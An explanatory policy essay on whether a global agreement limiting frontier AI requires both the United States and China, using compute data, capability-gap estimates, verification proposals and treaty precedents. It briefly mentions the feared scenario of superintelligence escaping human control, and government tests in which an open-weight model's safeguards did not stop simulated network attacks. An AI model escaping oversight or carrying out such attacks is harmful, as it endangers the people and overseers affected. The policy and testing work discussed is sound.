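# The US and Chinese positions as a precondition for a global AI agreement

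## What a global AI agreement would be, and what counts as a commitment

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between governments about how they will build, share or use AI systems. A global one would include most of the world's states. Governments have made several such promises since 2023, most of them loose. No two governments have yet agreed to limit how capable AI may become. Many researchers who fear a catastrophe from very advanced AI want that limit above all. Most drafts of it give a special role to the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the strongest systems.

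Those systems are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT. The frontier moves, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is. Governments have agreed on roughly this meaning. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, refers to models which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a programme with one co-lead in Beijing and another in Cambridge, also defines the term by what a model can do and sets no minimum size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some people instead use "frontier" for any model that could pose large-scale risks. A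 model can stay dangerous long after better ones have overtaken it.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Engineers measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that shook American stock markets in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 4 followed by 24 zeros. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a key determinant of capability. Better algorithms and data also matter, and they let later teams train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

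The capability gap is how far the follower's best models trail the leader's, usually given in months. As of December 2026, the United States leads. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and American companies still lead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. Estimates of the gap vary. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts it at about six months, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of up to nine. President Donald Trump told reporters in September that it was at least a year, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* from CBS News. American debates about slowing down tend to depend on the size of the gap. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*,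 by Qian, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental tasks. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing is therefore a dialogue about AI, and it may not cover superintelligence.

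### Four kinds of agreement

A political declaration is a public text in which governments state shared aims without binding themselves in law. The Bletchley Declaration is the usual example. In November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it and resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. They set no penalty for failing to do so, and no date beyond a hope of meeting again in 2024. Having both powers there was useful, but a declaration serves much the same purpose if one of them stays away, because it still records a shared view, though on behalf of fewer people.

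A bilateral understanding is a point on which two governments say they agree, often without signing anything. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Such an understanding requires both countries by definition, so it is not evidence that a wider agreement would also require both.

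A framework treaty on how AI is used legally binds its members to general duties and leaves much of the detail to them. The existing one comes from the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified the treaty, so it is not yet bound by it. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not list China among the 21 signatories, and by October 2026 only the European Union had ratified. The treaty can take effect without either the United States or China because it needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. That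 is a sensible design for a treaty on use, since a rule about what Norwegian authorities may do with AI protects people in Norway whatever the United States and China do.

Binding limits on how capable AI may become are different, and exist only as proposals. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. This ceiling is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as it allows. The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build more capable AI without exceeding the ceiling. *International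 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also argues against relying on a compute ceiling alone, because AI would keep improving beneath it.

The main reason to limit compute, even though the worry is capability, is that chips can be counted. Finke thinks governments could in principle write the limit in terms of abilities, for instance by forbidding any system that can copy itself without help. But no one yet has a description of such abilities that a determined developer couldn't evade.

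An agreement to limit AI capability is seriously weakened if either the United States or China stays out. If the United States stops at the ceiling and a Chinese company does not, the dangerous model still arrives, somewhat later and from a different country, and the United States has given up its lead without removing the risk. The same is true if China stops and an American company does not. The common claim that no AI agreement can work without both countries is therefore too broad. It is wrong about treaties on use, trivially true of bilateral deals, and at least plausible for limits on capability.

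### How much a promise is worth

Governments call many things agreements. One way to grade them is to ask how much a government would lose by breaking its word and whether anyone would notice. Most fit on a scale of six steps, and Washington and Moscow reached all six in nuclear arms control.

1. Agreeing to talk: in July 1968 the two governments announced that they would open negotiations on strategic weapons.
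2. A spoken or one-sided statement: President John F. Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that mankind must end war or war would end mankind.
3. A joint written statement: in Geneva in 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.
4. A specific promise with a date and a responsible body: in a treaty of 2002 the two sides undertook to cut their strategic warheads to at most 2,200 each by the end of 2012, and set up a joint commission to oversee the cuts.
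5. A promise the other side can check: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 came with detailed procedures for confirming that each side had made its cuts.
6. Restraint that costs something: in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 each side gave up most of its missile defences, and with them a possible military advantage.

The AI examples so far sit in the lower half. China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue between governments, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which is only the first step. The Lima understanding belongs on the second. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the statement before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), and the newspaper Dawn noted that China's official summary echoed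 the point. But each government published its own account of the meeting. Two separate accounts are weaker than one shared text, because each side chooses its own words and isn't responsible for the other's. Bletchley reaches the third step.

Bletchley ranks above Lima on this scale, even though the Lima sentence is about something definite and much of the Bletchley declaration is not. The scale measures only how firmly a government has committed itself, so readers have to judge separately whether what it promised is worth having.

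Legal form is a poor guide too. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is binding and has 95 signatories, but as Finke notes, no state that possesses nuclear weapons has signed it, so its members gave up weapons they did not have. A treaty can also rank high on the scale and still end. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, before it expired. The six steps would not have predicted either event.

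The fifth step is probably the hardest to reach for AI, because it requires verification, which Brundage (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, defines as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. Without verification, an agreement rests on trust, and the United States and China have little trust in each other. The World Internet Conference's programme aims for governments to make the same move, from statements of principle to practices that others can verify.

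Scher and colleagues argue that verification is already practical because frontier AI needs thousands of chips, which are expensive, specialised and therefore traceable. Their draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside monitored sites. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the hardware. Brundage is more cautious. He describes six largely independent methods, ranging from security features inside the chips to protection for whistleblowers, and concludes that states could eventually rely on them after significant progress on unsolved research problems.

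They differ partly over confidentiality. Brundage wants oversight that protects companies' and governments' secrets, while Scher and colleagues accept that inspections may leak sensitive information and list this among the drawbacks of their plan. A government that refused to take that risk would have to wait for technology that avoids it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also assumes that a state could spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

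### Necessary, sufficient and first

People who say that an AI agreement "depends on the United States and China" may mean any of three things. They may mean that both countries are necessary, so the agreement fails if either is left out. They may mean that the two are sufficient, so the rest of the world hardly matters once they have agreed. Or they may mean that the two must come first, so there is no point in anyone else starting until they do. These claims are easy to confuse, but a person can hold one without the others.

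Scher and colleagues think a global agreement needs both countries, which they call "essential stakeholders". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But they do not think an agreement between the two would be enough. Without enforcement elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to undermine it, probably within a couple of years. They believe a determined coalition led by the two countries could draw in nearly every other state or hold back those that refused. That claim depends on American and Chinese power and the willingness to use it, so it could turn out false even if both governments signed.

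Finke plans for the same weakness. His agreement would include China and the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, but he supposes that a country outside the agreement might still acquire enough chips to catch up. He therefore lets any party withdraw at four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has yet taken to build a frontier data centre.

The claim that the United States and China must join first is the easiest to assume without argument. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two countries are the founding members of the governing council, and other states join the coalition as it grows. This is a reasonable way to begin, and it limits the number of governments that must consent to a change of terms. But an agreement may eventually need a member without needing it at the start. Other states could write the text, try out inspections on their own data centres, and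 include a participation clause, which delays a treaty's entry into force until certain states have joined. The limit would then bind nobody until both powers had joined, so the other states would not be making a pointless sacrifice. It is much more doubtful whether Washington or Beijing would ever accept a text that others had written.

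## Why limits on frontier AI need both countries

A limit on AI capability seems to need both countries because if only one stopped, the other's companies could continue, and because the two together may be powerful enough to get the rest of the world to join. The evidence on where the chips are is good, but the evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had taken about 72% of the AI compute supplied worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, according to a Taiwanese news service report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch's researchers relied mainly on customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture. The American share rose from 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly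 figures as reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

China's share is larger, about 18%, when measured in chips instead of computing power. Many of its chips are weak, partly because of American export controls (government limits on selling chips abroad). The figures also show where chips went rather than who uses them. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, as Ahmed notes, so they have probably had access to more than 10%. The US Department of Commerce has recently tightened its rules on such rentals.

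Two data centres show the difference. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, runs one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX runs Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. This is an outside estimate. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch's researchers measured the cooling equipment on satellite photographs, worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much electricity the site could use, and estimated the chips inside from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site draws 170 megawatts and has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

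The 7% figure understates China's capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts a larger data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of Colossus 2. For the two countries as a whole, the ratio of US to Chinese capacity is about seven to one, half the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger.

China looks stronger when measured by electricity, but the comparison is misleading because China has plenty of power and too few good chips to use it. Horinger draws about 18% as much power as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists at 946 megawatts. Nationally, China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, compared with about 56 in the United States, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. But the same article cites a Goldman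 Sachs estimate that Chinese chips do only 10 to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones.

The US lead over China in AI computing power will probably not disappear soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. American companies are also expected to spend more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies will invest roughly $764 billion in AI infrastructure and related items in 2026, against about $102 billion for the major Chinese ones.

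China is the other country that has to sign because its developers have stayed near the frontier with far less compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Zhipu's models have stayed within months of the frontier. No third country's developers have done that so consistently. China's share of compute would not single it out. If the United States has 72% and China 10%, the rest of the world has about 18%, although that is spread over many countries and American cloud companies run some of it.

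### How far behind China is

The most common estimate is that Chinese AI models are about seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score and compares when each country's models reached a given level. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two that the developer could not have trained on, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

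The seven-month gap is an average over three years, and its size has varied. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China was probably closer to the US than usual in early 2026.

President Trump's figure is about twice as long. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News. He was explaining why he did not want to share technology with China, and a big lead helped his case. He did not say what he was comparing. He may have meant unreleased models, which outsiders cannot compare, or chips, where the American advantage is larger. If he meant released models, his figure fits the widest gap in Epoch's data and is well above the average.

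The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, Heffernan reports. The institute estimates that this advantage alone would give the United States a lead of roughly 13 months, but it puts the actual lead at 6.5 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This lets a follower pick up some of the leader's abilities cheaply. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation.

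Other measures make the gap look tiny. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record-low 6% in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and Heffernan cites 2.7% for March from Stanford University's AI Index. The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers to the same request. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. A percentage difference between these ratings means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That preference rate is useful for choosing a chatbot but is a poor guide to whether a model could help to attack a power grid.

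The size of the American lead over Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, depends on the test. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" that lead, citing its win in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that people see). The same month, British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would be concerned much more with hacking abilities like these than with web design.

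### What happens if one country stops

Scher and colleagues use a simple method for their estimates of six months for an American pause and a couple of years for one shared with China but not enforced elsewhere. They cite comparisons of AI models by Artificial Analysis, which scores them on a range of tests, and in effect treat the present gap as the time it would take to catch up.

Taken literally, the estimates show how much each country's signature would matter. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability six months before Chinese companies and two years before anyone else, and that no one's pace depends on anyone else's. The world would then reach that level when the fastest developer that hasn't stopped reaches it.

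| Who stops | Delay |
|---|---|
| China only | None |
| United States only | 6 months |
| Both | 24 months |

Limits on frontier AI gain six months if only the United States signs, none if only China signs, and 24 if both do. So each country has good reason to ask whether the other will sign before agreeing to anything itself.

The six-month estimate dates from November 2025 and has held up fairly well. CAISI's estimate is eight months, and Ahmed reports a later Epoch estimate of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the gap has probably grown. Artificial Analysis now gives the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, but it recently changed its method, which may explain part of the widening. If the US paused today, China would probably take slightly longer to catch up than it would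 have a year ago.

The figure of a couple of years is much harder to check, because so few developers outside the two countries come near the frontier. Epoch's data include one, the French company Mistral. Its Medium 3 model, from May 2025, scored about the same as a model that Anthropic had released the previous October, which would put France less than seven months behind. But the margin of error is very wide. At its lower end, Medium 3 was no better than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023, which would put France more than two years behind. Construction would not delay a rich country for long either. The shortest planned building time for even a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, according to Finke, though the country would still have to get the chips.

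A bigger problem with both estimates is that they measure how long the leader would stay ahead, not how long a pause would delay superintelligence. Chinese companies have kept up partly by learning from American ones. If the Americans stopped, the Chinese would soon have nobody ahead to learn from, and they would have far fewer chips than the Americans had. Suppose American companies are three years away from superintelligence, and Chinese companies on their own would progress half as fast. The Chinese would take six months to reach today's frontier and another six years to reach superintelligence, so the American pause would delay it by three and a half years. These numbers are made up, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far off superintelligence is. Still, a pause by one country might improve safety a good deal more than "six months" suggests.

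The United States would also lose its lead after those six months, which seems to be what worries American policymakers most. When Amodei ties any slowdown to the size of the American lead, he is talking about who is ahead and what China's government might do if it were ahead. Someone whose main fear is that AI will escape human control should care more about the total delay. The two fears support different policies, and people who cite the six months often don't say which fear they mean.

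A pause could shorten the wait, because engineers and investors who wanted to continue could move to wherever development was still legal. After a pact between the United States and China, that would mean third countries, so the wait may be less than a couple of years.

The argument also assumes that if one country stopped, the other would want to continue. That is a safe assumption about the United States at present, since Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". It is less clear that China would continue alone, though no American president could count on it to stop.

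### Total effort and the weakest link

Cuts in carbon emissions still help even if one country refuses to join a climate agreement. Whether the same is true of limits on AI depends on what the agreement is for. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts international problems by how the efforts of different countries combine. Solving some problems depends on total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the result depends on the sum of all the cuts. Other problems depend on the country that contributes least, the weakest link. Doctors found the last natural case of smallpox in Somalia in 1977. Had the disease survived there, every other country would have had to go on vaccinating, however thorough its own campaign had been.

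Most rules on how people use AI are total-effort rules. If countries that produce half of the world's AI-generated videos require a label on them, about half of those videos will carry one. If the United States or China refused, it would leave a large gap, roughly in proportion to the number of videos it makes. Some unlabelled fakes would cross borders and fool people elsewhere, but the labels on the other videos would still be useful.

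A ban on superintelligence is different because one violation is enough to defeat it. If one country builds superintelligence while 190 others keep to the ban, and it escapes human control as the ban's supporters fear, it will endanger the countries that held back as much as the one that built it. This argument depends on that fear. A government that expects AI to do its harm gradually, say through lost jobs and more cyberattacks, could reasonably think that every developer who stops makes things a little better. It would then have much less reason to wait for the other power.

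Smallpox is an imperfect comparison. The virus could have survived in any country with poor clinics, but only a country with skilled researchers and thousands of chips can build frontier AI. The weakest link is therefore the least willing of the few capable countries. Somalia also had nothing to gain from keeping smallpox, while a country that stays outside an AI limit might hope for a military or economic advantage. Barrett has a separate category, mutual restraint, for agreements not to do something, such as testing nuclear weapons. That category probably fits AI better, because each country has to give up something it may want.

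### Bringing in everyone else

Every capable country has to hold back, so an agreement between the United States and China is only a first step. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition persuade the others to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turn to economic sanctions if that fails.

The United States has most of the hard leverage over new developers, because they need thousands of advanced chips. American companies design the best ones, and China does not have enough for itself. But China can close off the alternatives. A country that Washington cuts off can now download a strong Chinese model and build on it, and in a few years it may be able to buy Huawei's chips. If Beijing cuts it off too, it will have almost no other source of chips or models. China can also veto sanctions at the United Nations Security Council, as can the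 United States, Russia, Britain and France.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Chips that a country already owns will keep working under sanctions, and many are outside the two powers. The countries best placed to continue frontier development are mostly American allies, so Washington might have to join Beijing in threatening France with sanctions over a French company's training run. Britain would also be an awkward case, since Epoch AI lists several of Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Some smaller places have leverage too, especially Taiwan, because it packages the chips.

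### What two signatures would miss

Even if both governments signed an agreement and their companies obeyed it, they could not recall the open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Kimi K3 is one of these. In British and American tests, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps against a simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI point out that this network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. A criminal group could still use the model as it is after an agreement took effect.

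Running a model takes far fewer chips than training a better one. A gang that downloads a model gets roughly the abilities it had at release, perhaps with some improvements, but can't advance the frontier. Open-weight models are therefore a serious gap in any agreement meant to prevent misuse. They are a smaller gap in an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, where they matter because they give developers in third countries a better starting point.

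The more serious difficulty is that training a capable model takes less and less compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In August 2025 it released a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, which had used less than a quarter as much and scored considerably higher on Epoch AI's index. China's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was five months older and had used perhaps ten times as much compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. For comparison, GPT-5.5 is about eight points ahead of GPT-5. Later that year, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) asked how such a small Chinese model could match the leading public American ones, and suggested that the simplest explanation is that its developer is very good at the work.

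If costs keep falling at this rate, countries that can't build a frontier model today will be able to build one as capable as today's in a few years, and eventually so will some companies and private groups. Two governments could enforce a limit now, but by then it might take the consent of ten. Costs would probably fall more slowly under a pause, because part of the saving comes from copying larger models, and nobody would be building those. But they would still fall, so the two governments would have to keep recruiting new members or lowering the limit for as long as they wanted the pause to last.

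## What earlier treaties show about members that cannot be left out

A participation clause lets a government ratify a treaty (give its final legal consent) without the risk of being the only one bound by it. Negotiators can make the treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by a certain number of states, by states that account for a certain share of the activity they want to limit, or by specific named states. Treaties on weapons and pollution have used all three conditions. The results help show how an AI treaty should treat the United States and China, and whether other countries could start one without them.

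### A worked example with ten states

No authority can force states to join a treaty or comply with it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what kinds of treaty could last without such enforcement. In its theory, a treaty is stable when no member would gain by leaving, given how the others would react, and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten identical states can each join an agreement to adopt some restraint. Each member loses 3.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint gives every state, whether or not it is a member, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so none does. Three members would each gain 3 and lose 3.5, which still leaves them worse off. With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so four is the smallest group that gains.

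A treaty with four members is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing their restraint and would give it up, so the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gains 4 as an outsider and would gain only 1.5 as a member. With four members, the ten states gain 26 in total, of which 24 goes to the six outside the treaty. If all ten took part, each would gain 6.5, for a total of 65.

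If a clause requires all ten states to join before the treaty takes effect, a state that refuses can no longer benefit from the others' restraint, because they won't restrain themselves unless it joins. Refusing would leave it 6.5 worse off, so it joins. In laboratory games, clauses that required every player worked very well. When a clause let some players stay out and still benefit, the others often deliberately blocked the deal, even though it would have left them better off, perhaps because it seemed unfair.

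The clause also gives every state a veto. Suppose restraint costs one of the ten states 12 instead of 3.5. That state would lose 2 by joining, so it refuses, and the other nine get nothing. A clause requiring only nine members would have given them 5.5 each. The nine could pay the reluctant state a little over 2 to join and still be far better off, but it knows that its consent is worth 58.5 to them in total and may ask for much more.

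Another weakness appears only once the treaty is running. If one of the ten members leaves, the other nine still gain 5.5 each by carrying on, so they have no reason to dissolve the treaty in protest. The state that left then gets 9 instead of 6.5. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* argues more generally that countries can renegotiate, and that with three or more of them there may be no treaty that sustains full cooperation by itself. Two countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time can sustain cooperation more easily, because each can respond to a breach by stopping too. This is a reason to build an AI treaty around a small core of members.

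In one respect, a limit on AI capability should be easier than this example, because a country that stays out and keeps building can't rely on the others' restraint to keep it safe. If the benefit came only when all ten held back, leaving would make each of them 6.5 worse off even without a clause. The clause would just reassure each state that it wasn't holding back in vain. But a government that doubts the danger, or hopes to gain something by reaching that capability first, is like the state that gives up 12 by holding back.

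### Getting started, and getting the rest to join

The five treaties below set very different conditions for entry into force.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | In force | Notable absentees at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Britain, Soviet Union and 40 others | 1970 | China, France |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11, with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | 1989 | China, India |
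| Ottawa Convention (landmines) | 40 | 1999 | United States, Russia, China |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide | 2005 | United States |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force | Not applicable |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mostly those used in refrigerators and air conditioners. *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required ratification by a minimum number of countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. A share rule like this makes the largest users hard to leave out without naming them. Any country with more than a third of world consumption could have kept the treaty from taking effect. The United States and the main European producers ratified in time, and the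 protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

The clause only got the treaty started. By the time China and India joined in the early 1990s, the members had given them two reasons to do so. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes a fund, created in 1990, through which rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of complying. By July 2007 the rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion. The members also banned trade with non-members in the chemicals and products containing them. In the ten-state example, the last state gets 9 by staying out of a treaty of nine and 6.5 by joining, so a trade penalty worth more than 2.5 is enough to bring it in.

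The members never had to impose the ban, because other countries believed they would. Many threats to punish outsiders are empty, because carrying them out usually hurts the countries that made them. This threat was credible because if members cut production and outsiders took over their customers, the members would want to block those imports for their own sake. When Russia later said it might not comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and Russia gave way. Scientists credit the protocol with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

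An AI treaty that included the United States could make a similar threat with chips. Washington already limits sales of advanced chips to China and thinks it gains from this, so other countries would believe a threat to do the same to a non-member. But the ozone treaty restricted chemicals that had fairly cheap substitutes, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. An AI company that had to stop training stronger models could keep selling its existing ones, but it would have no replacement product for which the treaty could create a market.

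### How Kyoto survived without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries only. To take effect, it had to be ratified by industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36.1%, signed the treaty in November 1998 but never ratified it, according to the United Nations treaty record, and President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001. The other industrialised countries accounted for 63.9%, which was enough, but without Russia's 17.4% they had only 46.5%, so Russia could decide alone whether the treaty took effect.

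Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reported that the ratification pushed the total over the required threshold. Russia had little to lose from the treaty itself. Its limit was its 1990 emissions, and after the collapse of Soviet industry it emitted nearly 29% less than that, so it could sell the difference to other countries. Canada and Japan also bargained harder after the Americans left. They worried that their industries would lose business to countries without limits, and insisted on generous credit for their forests before ratifying.

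The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in February 2005 without the United States, the largest emitter among the industrialized countries, but by then the remaining members had loosened its terms. Canada's emissions that year were about 30% above its limit, and it later withdrew. Barrett concluded that world emissions would have kept rising even if every country had joined and complied perfectly, because developing countries, including China, had no limits.

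The same could easily happen to a ceiling on the compute used to train AI. If the United States stayed out and each wavering government could ask for a somewhat higher ceiling as a condition of joining, the treaty might enter into force with a ceiling higher than any training run its members planned. A weak treaty on carbon dioxide was at least slightly better than none, but a compute ceiling that high would not delay superintelligence at all. The treaty might still leave some useful inspectors in place.

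### Forty-four vetoes over nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, under Article XIV of the text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Negotiators drew up the list from countries that took part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, including research reactors. The list includes every country that then had nuclear weapons, as well as Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire.

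Thirty years later, nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty needed two-thirds of the US Senate in 1999 but got 48 votes, with 51 against. No president has put it to a vote since.

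The long list made failure more likely, but this treaty would still not be in force if negotiators had named only the United States and China. The 179 states that have ratified it also cannot use its amendment procedure to shorten the list, because states can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force.

Even so, the treaty's members have built most of its monitoring network without the treaty being in force. The CTBTO, which runs the network, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified by the end of 2025. One of them, a Chinese station that detects low-frequency sound, was certified that year, although China has still not ratified the treaty. Floyd (2026), the organisation's head, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the network can detect an explosion about 3% as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and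 that it detected every test North Korea has declared. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is hard to credit for this drop, because the Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China a few weeks before the treaty opened for signature in 1996. They had already learned a great deal from testing and had little need for more. The treaty may have helped keep them from starting again. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the United States had not carried any out by September 2026.

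The nuclear powers gave up tests when they could largely do without them, whereas AI companies train larger models because they expect them to be better, so an unratified AI treaty would probably restrain its signatories much less than the test ban has. The test ban's monitoring is the part worth copying, since governments paid for hundreds of stations and agreed on how to run them without knowing whether the treaty would ever bind anyone.

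### China's 22 years outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a major power can join late. The United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts in 1967, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970. China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and could have undermined the treaty, did not join until 1992, the same year as France.

Most of the treaty worked in the meantime. Dozens of countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their reactors, a degree of outside control that Finke calls unprecedented at the time. West Germany's promise was useful to its neighbours whether or not China had made one.

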